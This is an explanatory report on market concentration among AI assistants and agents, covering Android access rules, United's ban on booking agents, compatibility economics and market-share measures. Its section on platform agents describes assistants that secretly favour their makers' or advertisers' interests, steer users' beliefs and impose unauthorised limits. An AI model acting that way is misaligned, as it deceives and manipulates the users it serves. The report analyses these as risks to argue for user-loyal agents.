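# Can standards and interoperability keep AI assistants from falling under one firm's control?

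## What is an AI intermediary, and what would it mean to capture the field?

An AI intermediary is an AI assistant or agent through which a person finds information, deals with services or communicates with other people. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. These assistants can answer questions, open web pages, fill in forms, send messages and pay for things. Software that plans and carries out tasks with little human input is usually called an "agent". Many consumers now use agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots to research products, look for deals and make purchases, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026).

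In 1988, before the technology existed, two of the internet's designers, Robert Kahn and Vint Cerf, proposed an early form of the idea. Their "Knowbots" were programs that would move between computer systems to carry out a user's wishes, as Whitt recounts in *Rise of the Knowmebots* (2025). People instead came to use the internet through browsers and then through phone apps. Whitt expects agents to become the leading interface and to absorb both.

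*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) compares intermediaries on three scales. An intermediary may represent one side, as a lawyer does, or go between the two, as a matchmaker does. It may advance its client's interests or someone else's. And it may pass things along neutrally or shape what the two sides can do with each other. The paper predicts that today's single-purpose agents will merge, from the user's point of view, into one digital concierge that handles most of what people now do online. Much then depends on whether a platform company runs that concierge for its own benefit (a "platform agent") or the user controls it (an "agent advocate"), and on whether people can choose among several concierges or one firm runs them all.

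### One request, five layers

Suppose a traveller in Brussels has a United Airlines ticket to Chicago for Tuesday, and her meeting moves to Thursday. On her Android phone, she asks an assistant, one that Google did not make, to change the flight.

Analysts divide the technology behind such a request into different sets of layers. Whitt uses three, taken from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz: applications, models and infrastructure. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* uses five: chips, cloud, data, models and applications. Both schemes describe what a company needs to build an assistant. A person using one also depends on her device and on the business the assistant contacts, so the request is easier to follow through five slightly different layers: phone, assistant, model, cloud and chips, and outside services.

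**The phone and its operating system.** Google controls Android and therefore what other companies' software can do on the phone. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, identifies four kinds of access an assistant needs: ways for the user to summon it, data about the user's situation, the ability to act on the device, and the system's own model resources. In the traveller's case, the assistant must be able to wake at her voice command, read the booking on her screen, control United's app, and use whatever AI model comes with the phone. Google could block her request by withholding any of these, or make the assistant work less well by granting only partial access.

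In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, stated that rival assistants had only restricted access to key Android functions while Google's own AI services had full access. It ordered Google to give rivals equal access to 11 Android features in the EU, free of charge (European Commission, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, 2026). About 60% of EU users have an Android device (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026), but users will see the changes only from July 2027. Until then the traveller may have to open her assistant by hand and tap through United's app herself.

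**The assistant.** The company that runs the assistant chooses which Thursday flights to show, and in what order. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform companies to favour their own products, or sellers that buy advertisements or share revenue. The traveller would find this hard to notice, because she sees a sensible flight and never learns of the cheaper one. The company can also charge her a subscription, charge the airline a commission, or build limits into the software that block whole types of task.

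Some assistant companies train their own AI model and others rent one. A developer that rents out its model can raise the price, end the contract, or keep the strongest version for itself and a few partners, a risk the OECD calls selective access. For now, renters have alternatives. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, and over the same period its price index for models of a given quality fell by nearly 80%. An assistant company can also use an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt it. But the cost of a task such as rebooking a trip may have fallen much less than the index, or risen, because providers bill by the token, a small unit of text, and agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

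**Cloud and chips.** Most large models run on specialised chips in data centres. The OECD cites 2023 figures that put the three largest cloud providers' share of the world market at 74% and Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at 90%. Those figures are three years old, but *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy's study of competition in AI, also describes the upstream layers as more concentrated than the downstream ones. A chip maker can't see individual users' requests, so it can't block a particular person's flight booking. But a supplier can favour large customers, and a cloud provider with its own assistant can give that assistant better prices or priority when capacity is scarce, which makes a rival's assistant slower or more expensive for everyone who uses it.

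**Outside services.** Finally, the assistant has to deal with United, and here the request fails. On November 11, 2026, United became the first US airline to announce a ban on outside AI agents booking tickets for travellers (Vasile, *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*, 2026). The ban covers parts of United's own digital platforms and access through travel agencies and aggregators. An assistant can still find a United flight but may not book it or change a reservation (Dundas, *United to AI Booking Bots*, 2026). Schlappig's *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents"* (2026) says the wording is so broad that it could also affect tools that search for seats payable with frequent-flyer miles.

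United said that customers who share their passwords with an assistant may expose sensitive information, and that the assistant may buy things or spend miles by mistake. It added that agents could break federal rules, such as the one requiring passengers to confirm in person that their bags contain no banned items. The concern about passwords is serious, but the baggage rule seems to have more to do with checking in than with moving a flight by two days. Airlines also have a commercial motive. Aviation Week reports that they risk losing influence over pricing, paid extras and loyalty if agents come to control shopping and booking. United bars only "unauthorized" agents, so it remains free to admit some later on its own terms, perhaps for a fee.

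A single firm may hold several of these layers. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (2026) divides the stack into four layers and describes Google as the only company native to all of them. Google also has Android. If the traveller had used Gemini, Google could have handled her request at every stage except the airline's.

### The terms of the debate

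Most proposals for keeping the field open rely on interoperability, the ability of separately made systems to work together. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) distinguish technical interoperability, which connects systems, from regulatory interoperability, which makes different countries' rules consistent. The trip involves only the technical kind.

Vertical interoperability connects systems at different levels, such as the traveller's assistant and her phone, or the assistant and United's booking system. Horizontal interoperability connects competing systems at the same level. Email is the standard example, since Gmail and Outlook compete but their users can write to each other. On the trip, horizontal interoperability would let the traveller's assistant agree on the new meeting time with a colleague's assistant from another company.

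Vertical and horizontal interoperability differ in which side has more power. Whitt, drawing on a 2022 report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, explains that vertical access runs one way, from the platform that grants it to outside firms. Horizontal links can run in both directions. They also spread network effects, the gains a service's users get as more people join, across the whole market, so a new assistant with a hundred users could still connect them to colleagues who use other assistants.

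To do this, the two systems need a protocol, a published set of rules for the messages they exchange. A rebooking protocol would fix how an assistant states the ticket number, the new date and the highest acceptable fare, and how the airline's system confirms the change. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), first published by Anthropic, connects AI applications to outside tools and data. An open standard is a specification that anyone may read and implement, usually maintained by a body with several members. The traveller's confirmation email uses open standards, so it arrives whichever company runs her mailbox. If United alone wrote the rebooking protocol, United could change it at any time. An open standard would not oblige United to accept the assistant's request, but United could no longer refuse on the grounds that the systems cannot understand each other.

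Suppose the traveller wants to switch to another assistant. Her switching cost is whatever she would lose in money, time or accumulated data. Her current assistant has a record of her preference for aisle seats, her mileage number and her dislike of early departures. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a general-purpose assistant will be harder to leave than a website because it builds up a detailed picture of its user over years. Data portability, the ability to take data held by one service to another, would lower her switching cost, but a file of past bookings may hold only part of what the old assistant had inferred about her.

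She could also avoid the choice by asking two assistants for Thursday flights. Using competing services at the same time is called multi-homing. According to *Contested Ground*, business customers already do this with AI providers, probably because they remember being locked in by earlier technology purchases.

A gatekeeper is a firm whose platform others must pass through to reach users. It is also a legal status under the EU's 2022 Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties of access and fairness on large digital platforms designated by the European Commission. The Commission designated Android and several other Google services in September 2023, which allowed it to order Google to open the phone to rival assistants. United Airlines is also a gatekeeper in the everyday sense for anyone holding a United ticket, but the DMA does not require it to give anyone's assistant access because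 it is not a large digital platform.

### Three degrees of concentration

People who worry that one company will "win" AI can mean very different outcomes, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The mildest outcome is a leading share of users, which would show up in usage figures. One assistant might handle half of all requests, and the next a fifth. This lead alone gives limited power. If the leading assistant began to hide the cheap Thursday flights, its users could go elsewhere, provided that they noticed and could switch easily. It also matters how long leaders stay in front. The OECD finds that a model developer typically stays at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months. The number of developers at that frontier rose from two to eight in three years.

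Control of a gate that rivals need is more serious, and a firm can have it without leading in assistants. One sign is a gap in performance that product quality can't explain. The same assistant may work well on one phone and badly on another, or the platform owner's assistant may do things on the device that no competitor's can, however good the competitor's model. Another sign is that rivals pay for access or petition regulators for it. On the Commission's account, Android fits this description. How much a gate matters depends on how easily people can get around it. United controls access to its own seats, but a traveller can fly to Chicago with another airline, whereas she has to buy a different phone to get around Google's gate.

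Total capture means that one firm, or a few acting together, sets the terms on which everyone else can use, supply or reach people through AI. The test is whether the traveller would still face terms set by the same firm or group after changing her phone, her assistant and her airline. This is a better test than counting brands, since a dozen assistants might all rent the same model from one company, or a handful of supposed rivals might impose matching terms. Another sign of capture would be that airlines paid whatever commission the firm asked, because passengers would not see their flights otherwise. New assistants would also need the firm's permission to launch, and the firm could worsen its terms for everyone and lose almost no one.

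By that test, nobody had captured the field by December 2026. United's ban is some evidence of this, because an airline that could reach its passengers only through one firm's assistant would be very unlikely to turn that assistant away. Control of gates, however, already exists on most European users' phones.

Whether things will go further than this depends on three questions. The first is whether the field will concentrate. The OECD's evidence is mixed, since models have many developers and falling prices, but chips and cloud have a few entrenched suppliers. The second is whether concentration would be bad. That isn't obvious, because a single assistant with the power to make United cooperate would have got the traveller to Chicago on Thursday. The third is whether standards and access rules can prevent concentration. A legal order is opening Android to rival assistants in Europe, but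 it does not bind United or affect who owns the chips.

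## Does the market for AI assistants tend toward a single winner?

On present evidence, the market is heading toward a few large firms rather than one. Training a leading AI model costs so much that few companies can keep doing it, which favours large firms. But assistants largely lack the network effects that helped single firms dominate several earlier digital markets. ChatGPT, the first assistant to become popular, has lost share since mid-2025, though the size of the loss depends heavily on the measure used.

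### The cost of keeping up

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of an AI model into three parts: a large fixed cost to train a general model, a smaller fixed cost each time the company adapts it to a particular use, and a small cost for each request it answers. The paper cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. A company with more users can spread the training cost over more requests, so it can charge less or spend more on the next model.

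There are also economies of scope, meaning that one product line makes the next one cheaper. The model that changes a flight can also edit a letter or check code. A company that already has such a model can enter a new business for the cost of adapting it, while a specialist would have to build or rent one.

Scarce inputs add to the advantage of early leaders. Good engineers prefer employers with plenty of computing power, so newcomers must pay a premium to hire them away. Data is also becoming harder to get. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Such blocking hurts a newcomer more than a company that already owns a video site or a social network.

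The market can support fewer AI companies if the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than earnings. Suppose AI companies together earn $60 billion a year above their running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each of them $10 billion a year. The market can then support six companies. If that cost triples while earnings only double, it can support four. Such an increase in cost is realistic, since spending on computing for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether expected profits will keep pace.

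Some firms have already dropped out of the competition. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, which developed its own models, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs played an important part in all three deals.

However, a company content to stay slightly behind the leader may be able to spend much less. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $340 million, while training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, cost $5.4 million. Du attributes the difference to DeepSeek's more economical design, because US and Chinese firms paid about the same for each unit of computing. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run and leave out the failed experiments before it, so a newcomer would need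 far more than $5.4 million, though perhaps still less than the leader spends.

### Price competition and what may follow it

When Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft in September 2023, they described a market with one clear leader, OpenAI's GPT-4. Fourteen months later, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. On a leaderboard where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, OpenAI's top model scored 37 points more than Google's, which meant it would win only about 55% of the time. xAI, founded in March 2023, took third place within 17 months.

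Prices also fell, with OpenAI cutting its price for a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their running costs. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, the textbook case in which firms selling identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

The leading models were still close in quality in 2026. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's monthly compilation, lists scores for the flagship models of May 2026. On a test of fixing software bugs, GPT-5.5 scored 88.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 80.6% on that test, but it was slightly ahead of both on graduate-level science questions.

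Price competition has been much stronger among cheap models than among the best ones. Du estimates that prices in the cheapest tier halve every 1.1 years, though the data fit that rate loosely, and finds no steady decline among flagship models. In November 2026, Anthropic charged $0.50 per million output tokens for its small Claude Haiku 5.5, while OpenAI charged $50 for its top model, GPT-6 Astra. High prices can still fall sharply when a rival arrives. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, and DeepSeek then offered a comparable model for $0.55.

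Even so, the market may not stay competitive. If prices cover only the cost of running a model, nobody earns back the cost of training it. Some firms must then leave, find a way to charge more, or pay for AI out of other profits. Meta, for instance, could give away its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising. Korinek and Vipra point out that in many digital platform markets, a crowd of entrants competed at a loss for years, each hoping to be the survivor, until one or a few remained and raised their profits. Economists call the last stage tipping, when a small lead grows until one firm holds nearly the whole market.

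### Which forces act on assistants

Korinek and Vipra name four forces that tipped earlier platform markets toward a single winner: economies of scale and scope, network effects, learning from users' data, and users' inertia. Economies of scale clearly apply to AI. It is less clear whether the others do, because an assistant's users don't get the same things from one another as a social network's users do.

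Network effects are weak so far. A person who asks ChatGPT for help with a letter gains almost nothing when a stranger joins ChatGPT, whereas a messaging service is useless without other users. This could change as assistants do more on people's behalf, because a large user base indirectly benefits each user by attracting services that work with the assistant. If United Airlines connected to outside assistants one at a time, it would probably begin with the one that most of its passengers used. That assistant would attract more passengers because it could rebook United flights, which would give other airlines more reason to connect to it.

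Software developers can also push the market toward a single winner by favouring the largest assistant. In November 2023 OpenAI began to let outsiders build custom versions of ChatGPT. They built more than a hundred thousand in the following year, some connected to travel planners or mathematical software. Korinek and Vipra thought this might be the first step in turning ChatGPT into a platform. How strongly developers favour one assistant depends on how much work it takes to offer the same tool on others, because a developer who can write one connection that works with every assistant has no reason to favour the largest.

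Companies can use conversations with users to improve their models, so a popular assistant could get better faster and become more popular still. This effect is real but probably modest. Korinek and Vipra say that this kind of data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a trailing firm can benefit more from additional data than the leader if the value of each new example falls quickly enough. For example, a company with a million conversations about rebooking flights may learn little from the next million.

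People tend to stay with a product they open out of habit, and an assistant's memory of its user strengthens that inertia. Unlike a network effect, memory gives the larger firm no special advantage in winning someone who has never used an assistant. It makes each firm's existing users harder for rivals to win over, which protects small firms as well as large ones.

A laboratory with better models can use them to write code and build the next model faster, so its lead in capability might also grow without any help from users. Korinek and Vipra see this as a possible route to a large monopoly, provided further progress does not become harder too quickly.

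Vertical integration brings several layers of the business into one company. This can guarantee supply, make the parts fit together better and lower prices, since a firm that designs its own chips, as Google does, avoids paying a chip maker's profit margin. But an integrated firm can also withhold what its rivals need, or keep them from reaching customers, for example by making its own assistant the default on a phone. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier while developing competing models, and they warned that it could use this position to strangle OpenAI. A firm could therefore win the market for assistants with an ordinary product if it controlled something its rivals needed.

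### What compatibility changes

Interoperability acts on only some of these forces. A simple model shows which, and why large firms often resist it. It follows the approach of the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, who published a classic analysis of compatibility between competing networks in 1985. With two firms, i and j, a user's value from choosing firm i is

q_i + a(n_i + θn_j) − p_i

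Here q_i is the quality of firm i's product, p_i is its price, and n_i and n_j are the numbers of users at the two firms. The number a is the value of each additional reachable user. Compatibility, θ (theta), runs from 0, where the firm's users can deal only with one another, to 1, where they can deal with the other firm's users equally well.

To see which firm a user will prefer, subtract firm j's value from firm i's:

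(q_i − q_j) + a(1 − θ)(n_i − n_j) − (p_i − p_j)

The middle term is the advantage from size alone. Suppose a is 0.1 and two assistants charge the same price. The large one has 80 users, and the small one has 20 users and a quality lead of 5.

| Compatibility (θ) | Network value, large firm | Network value, small firm | Large firm's size advantage | Small firm's quality lead | User prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
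| 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 5 | Large, by 1 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 5 | Small, by 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Small, by 5 |

Without compatibility, people choose the worse product because everyone else has chosen it. Each new user widens the gap in size, so the market tips toward one product. In this example, the better product wins once the degree of compatibility, θ, exceeds one sixth, so even crude compatibility is enough.

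The large firm has a reason to prefer a low θ. Moving from no compatibility to full compatibility would benefit its own users by 2 each and the small firm's users by 8 each, so the large firm would lose its lead of 6. Without compatibility, that lead would let it charge up to 6 more than an equally good rival without losing customers. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large existing networks tend to oppose compatibility even where it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

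There are exceptions. Two firms of equal size have no size advantage to protect, and compatibility makes both products more valuable, which may attract people who would otherwise have used neither. A leader may also accept compatibility if it is confident of winning on quality. A company can therefore support open connections while it is catching up and lose interest once it is ahead.

Compatibility does not reduce a difference in quality. If the large firm's product had been better by 5, full compatibility would have cut its total advantage from 11 to 5, leaving it comfortably ahead. In AI, economies of scale work mainly through quality and price, so a company that can afford a much better model will attract users however well its rivals' systems connect to its own.

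Much also depends on a. If it is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the large firm's size advantage without compatibility is only 0.6, and a small difference in quality or personal taste outweighs it. Ordinary chatbots seem close to this case. Compatibility should matter more for agents that deal with airlines, shops and other people's agents, because much of their value depends on how many of these they can reach.

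### How concentrated the field is now

Economists commonly measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies called a market highly concentrated if it scored above 1,800.

The best-known figures on users come from the data company Sensor Tower. Its data, reported in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026), put ChatGPT's share at 46.4% at the end of May 2026, Gemini's at 27.7% and Claude's at 10.3%. The squares of these shares add up to 3,026. According to Tech Digest (2026), each of the other assistants had less than 5%, so together they could add at most about 75. The HHI was therefore between roughly 3,030 and 3,100, about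 what three equal firms would produce.

The result is very different when usage is measured in sessions, the separate occasions on which someone uses a website or an app. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT accounted for 61.35 billion of the 76 billion sessions on six chatbots in September 2026. ChatGPT's share alone contributes over 6,500 to the HHI. The other five would bring the total to between 6,600 and 6,900, depending on how the remaining sessions are divided among them.

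The newest figures cover website visits. Momentic, using estimates from the data company Similarweb, gives ChatGPT 56.6% of visits to seven assistants in October 2026, Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. That makes a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, of about 3,970.

| What is counted | Month | ChatGPT's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, web and apps (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 3,030–3,100 |
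| Visits, web only (Similarweb) | October 2026 | 56.6% | 3,970 |
| Sessions, web and apps (Graphite) | September 2026 | 81% | 6,600–6,900 |

The difference in months explains little of the gap, since ChatGPT's share of web visits rose by less than four percentage points between May and September on Momentic's figures. Most of the gap arises because one measure counts people and the other counts how often they return. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that an average user spends about 215 minutes a month with ChatGPT, 120 with Claude and 100 with Gemini. Multiplying these times by Tech Newsday's user counts (1.1 billion, 245 million and 662 million) gives ChatGPT about 71% of the time spent on the three assistants, compared with 55% of their users.

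Phone apps raise the session figure further. ChatGPT's roughly 6 billion monthly web visits are only about a tenth of its sessions, and the rest take place in its app. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* (2026), an earlier edition of the same research, explains that a web visit lasts until the user has been inactive for half an hour, while an app session is a single period of active use. Someone who opens an app six times in an hour may therefore be counted six times, while someone who keeps returning to a browser tab may be counted once. This inflates the share of any assistant that people use mainly on their phones. Graphite sells marketing services for AI search, and its chief executive acknowledges a financial interest in showing that AI use is large, but this is not an obvious reason to favour ChatGPT over other chatbots.

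The user figures have the opposite bias. In a report on web use, Sensor Tower (2026) counts each person once per brand, however many devices they have, so someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini appears in both totals. If one user in five used two assistants and everyone else used one, there would be 120 entries for every 100 people. ChatGPT's 46.4% of entries would then mean that about 56% of all users used it. The headline that ChatGPT had lost its majority is correct for its share of entries, but most users of AI assistants probably still use it.

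Statcounter, a popular source of market-share figures, appears to track how often assistants send people to other websites, not how often people use the assistants. Momentic notes that ChatGPT's share on Statcounter fell from 80% to 52% between September and October 2026, while its share of web visits moved by less than one percentage point.

### Who gained from ChatGPT's decline

ChatGPT's lead has shrunk since 2025, though estimates of its size differ. Its share of web visits fell from 79.0% in May 2025 to 54.7% in April 2026, lowering the HHI from about 6,350 to about 3,840. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports a similar drop, from about 76% to 53% in the year to May 2026. Graphite's estimate of ChatGPT's share of sessions also fell, from 89.4% in late 2025 to 81%, but part of that fall may come from a change in method, because the later edition covers six chatbots instead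 of five.

Two smaller rivals closed much of the gap within a year, even though the leader had started with nearly four fifths of all visits. This is fairly strong evidence against the view that the first popular assistant would win everything, because powerful network effects should have widened the leader's lead.

But few people seem to have abandoned ChatGPT. Its monthly web visits stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion from July 2025 to October 2026, while use of its app kept growing. Over the year to October 2026, Gemini and Claude together added about 2.5 billion monthly web visits, while ChatGPT lost only about 0.1 billion. ChatGPT's share fell mostly because its rivals grew, which can happen even if users rarely switch. Inertia may therefore hold back competition more once most people who want an assistant have one. There is a hint of this in the months after May 2026, when growth in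 total web visits paused, ChatGPT regained some share, and the HHI edged back up, reaching 3,970 in October.

Gemini's rise fits the theory that control of related products decides who wins, since Google could promote it through Android, its search engine and its office software. Claude's rise is harder to explain that way. Anthropic has no phone or search engine, yet Claude's share of web visits rose from 1.4% in May 2025 to 11.7% in October 2026.

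Measured by visits, ChatGPT's lost share has gone to other large firms, and the combined share of smaller assistants has hardly changed. At each date in Momentic's series, the three largest assistants together held between 90% and 94% of visits, although the assistant in third place changed. The series leaves out Meta AI, which people use inside Meta's other apps, and the main Chinese-language assistants, so it understates the variety of the world market.

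Shares also differ widely between countries, which a world average does not show. Among these seven assistants, ChatGPT had 68.2% of visits in the United Kingdom in September 2026, Gemini narrowly led in Italy, and DeepSeek had 73.2% in China. Domestic assistants outside this group are even larger in China. A firm could come close to controlling access to people in one country while facing strong rivals worldwide.

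### Do people use more than one assistant?

An assistant's power over businesses that want to reach its users depends on both its market share and whether those users also use other assistants, which is called multi-homing. An airline that refuses to deal with ChatGPT loses little if its passengers also use Gemini, which limits what OpenAI can demand even if ChatGPT's share is very large.

Most people seem to use only one AI assistant. Andreessen Horowitz reported that for most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another big provider. Only 9% of consumers paid for more than one subscription among ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the coding tool Cursor. The firm thought the market might end up "winner take most". In early 2026, Fortune cited a finding by the data company Apptopia that one in five AI users now used several apps. The two sources count different things, so the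 higher figure is weak evidence that using several assistants is becoming more common.

Flat monthly fees discourage people from subscribing to more than one AI assistant. The fee is the same however little they use the service, so someone who splits the same work between two assistants pays two fees. Korinek and Vipra suggest that aggregators, which offer several companies' models for a single fee, could solve this problem.

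Frequent use may also become habit. In September 2026, ChatGPT's web visitors came back 12 times on average, compared with about 8 times for Gemini and Claude. Epoch AI, a research group, found that people spent 17 minutes a day in the ChatGPT app in November 2025 and about 11 in the Gemini app, but Gemini's figure had more than doubled since March. Neither measure is a retention rate, because neither follows the same people over time to show how many leave.

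Software companies behave differently from consumers. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models through the same interface. He collected daily usage data from January to April 2025 and examined four popular apps, two for programming and two for chatting with invented characters. All four used a mix of models from different companies. In both programming apps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second.

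Fradkin also found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but use of competing companies' models did not visibly change. Claude remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it cost more than twice as much for input and scored lower on a coding test. Fradkin takes this as a sign that models differ in ways that suit different customers. In the compatibility model, such differences in taste would let a smaller firm survive, because customers who prefer its product would stay even if its rival had more users.

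Fradkin's results are weaker evidence of ordinary people's habits. They leave out ChatGPT's own app and others like it, and people who choose OpenRouter probably care more than most about being able to switch. Fradkin could also see only each app's total use, so a programming app may show an even mix of Claude and Gemini even if each of its users sticks to one of them.

### Many models, few assistants

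The supply of models to developers seems to have become less concentrated. Du finds that the HHI for running language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% in 18 months. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that regulators have less reason to intervene soon.

The direction is plausible and fits the fall in prices, but the exact numbers deserve little weight. Du had no data on sales volumes and estimated the shares from proxies that he does not identify. He also calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated" based on a threshold of 2,500, but it would still be highly concentrated under the 1,800 threshold of the 2023 guidelines.

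More importantly, Du's shares are for models, not assistants. Cheap models from many suppliers ought to help small assistant companies, which can rent what they can't afford to build, but so far this has not been enough. Perplexity, which sends its users' questions to other companies' models, had 60% fewer web visits in October 2026 than a year earlier. Most of its US users are on its app, so the web figure may exaggerate the decline. Still, a new assistant company now seems to have less trouble finding a good model than getting people to switch from the assistant they already use.

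## What is gained by having several assistants instead of one?

Having several assistants mainly protects people from the companies behind them. When one company raises its prices, starts favouring advertisers or has an outage, its users can switch to another. Several assistants give less protection against mistakes, because models from different companies often get the same things wrong.

Supporters of having several assistants give five reasons: better and cheaper service, the ability to leave a disloyal assistant, protection against one firm steering everyone, a backup when a provider fails, and a choice among assistants with different values. These reasons rest on different assumptions, so some can hold even if others don't.

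### Competition on price and quality

Competition helps users if they can judge what they are getting and switch easily. They can benefit even when the assistants are similar, since price cuts tend to be deepest when products are nearly identical. Quality is harder to judge than price, but a traveller with a second assistant can compare its list of flights with the first one's.

A stronger version of the argument is that many specialists can outperform one generalist. In *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues compare relying on a single model to asking a family doctor to perform brain surgery. They propose independent "judges" that rate thousands of models and a "router" that sends each question to the most suitable one. Several of the researchers work for Martian, which develops such routers.

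In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how much accuracy could improve with a router, which chooses a model to answer each question. On a hard multiple-choice test, the best of 15 models answered 85% of questions correctly, while a perfect router would have reached 97%. On an easier mix of tests, the figures were 92.3% and 96.7%. The best of four real routers Chen tried on that mix achieved about 9% of the possible gain, because it is hard to tell from a question which model will answer it correctly. So a group of models may be able to answer more questions than any one of them, but users can't easily get that benefit.

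### The power to leave

An assistant may put its maker's interests ahead of its user's. Users can remedy this by switching if they can notice the problem, another assistant serves their interests better, and switching takes little money or effort. Kapoor and colleagues make the fullest case for creating such an alternative.

The first successful agents will probably be platform agents, run by today's platform companies or by firms that hope to replace them, such as OpenAI and xAI. Platform companies already have users and data on how people work, and they can buy or obstruct smaller rivals. They have also spent billions on AI and will want a return.

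Surveillance would then become more harmful. Today's recommendation systems rely on statistical patterns across billions of people and have little effect on most individuals, which is why few people click on a given advertisement. An agent that handles someone's email, shopping and travel would know them as well as a close friend does, and the company that owns it could use that knowledge to influence them personally. That knowledge would also make it harder for them to switch to another company's agent, especially if the first company made its agents work best with each other.

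The agent would choose what its user reads and how to present it, which could slowly change what she believes and wants. The company could also build limits into the agent that enforce rules nobody had authorized the company to make.

An agent advocate would run on its user's device or in an encrypted private cloud, so she would control its records. It could visit a platform for her and bring back what she wanted without the advertising, or set up a group chat among friends who use different messaging services. It could also decide whether to pay a few cents for an article, a choice too small to be worth her time. Buyers and sellers would each have their own representative, whereas today they often share an intermediary that profits from both.

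Kapoor and colleagues make three demands:

- Broad public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own. An advocate that rents its model from a platform company could lose it whenever the company changed its strategy.
- Open standards for interoperability and safety. These would cover how agents communicate and the credentials that show who is answerable for each one. Independent clearinghouses would watch agents' transactions for fraud and collusion.
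- Market regulation. Regulators could forbid platforms to shut agents out of the pages people use, perhaps require them to offer direct access for software, and apply data portability rules to agents from the start.

One objection to the paper's argument is that platform agents may never become a serious problem, because agents could remain unreliable or expensive, or because sellers could block them. Another is that people may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent. Kapoor and colleagues reply that promoting advocates would be justified even if only some of the harms they predict occur. Agents' reliability is less in doubt than when they wrote, now that many consumers shop with agents, but United's ban shows that sellers can resist them.

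Another objection is that advocates are not feasible. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, the companies that build advocates will face the same temptations as platforms, and earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed. The reply is that agents can weaken platforms' network effects by working across them, and that a company can build an advocate without a platform's cooperation. This is only partly convincing, because an advocate still needs United's cooperation to book a United flight, and the companies that build advocates would still have a profit motive.

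Critics also point out that advocates would not prevent fraud, harmful interactions between agents or job losses. Kapoor and colleagues accept this but maintain that, with suitable safeguards, advocates would be a Pareto improvement on platform agents: better for some people and worse for nobody. That claim seems too strong, since they also concede that a decentralised market would be riskier and might embolden criminals.

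The argument depends more on whether assistants are loyal than on how many there are. One assistant would be enough if it were reliably loyal, while ten platform agents could all exploit their users. But nobody can guarantee that an assistant will stay loyal, so users need others they can switch to.

### Steering, breakdowns and values

If there were only one assistant, its owner could steer almost everyone toward one candidate or one shop at once. With several owners, each can steer only its own users, and people who compare answers may notice the steering. This protection works even if every assistant runs on the same model, because each owner decides separately what to promote. It fails if the owners cooperate or share an interest, and it is weak if one of them has most of the users.

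Assistants owned by different firms can still share a slant picked up in training. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. On average, all three overestimated the chance that an event would happen by 7 to 14 percentage points.

A second provider is also a backup when the first has an outage, goes bankrupt or withdraws a product. It is a less reliable backup if the same problem can affect both. Suppose each of two assistants is down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down at the same time for less than one hour a year. If half of each assistant's outages come from a cloud provider they share, that rises to about 44 hours. Users also need a working account with the second provider, but most people seem to use only one assistant.

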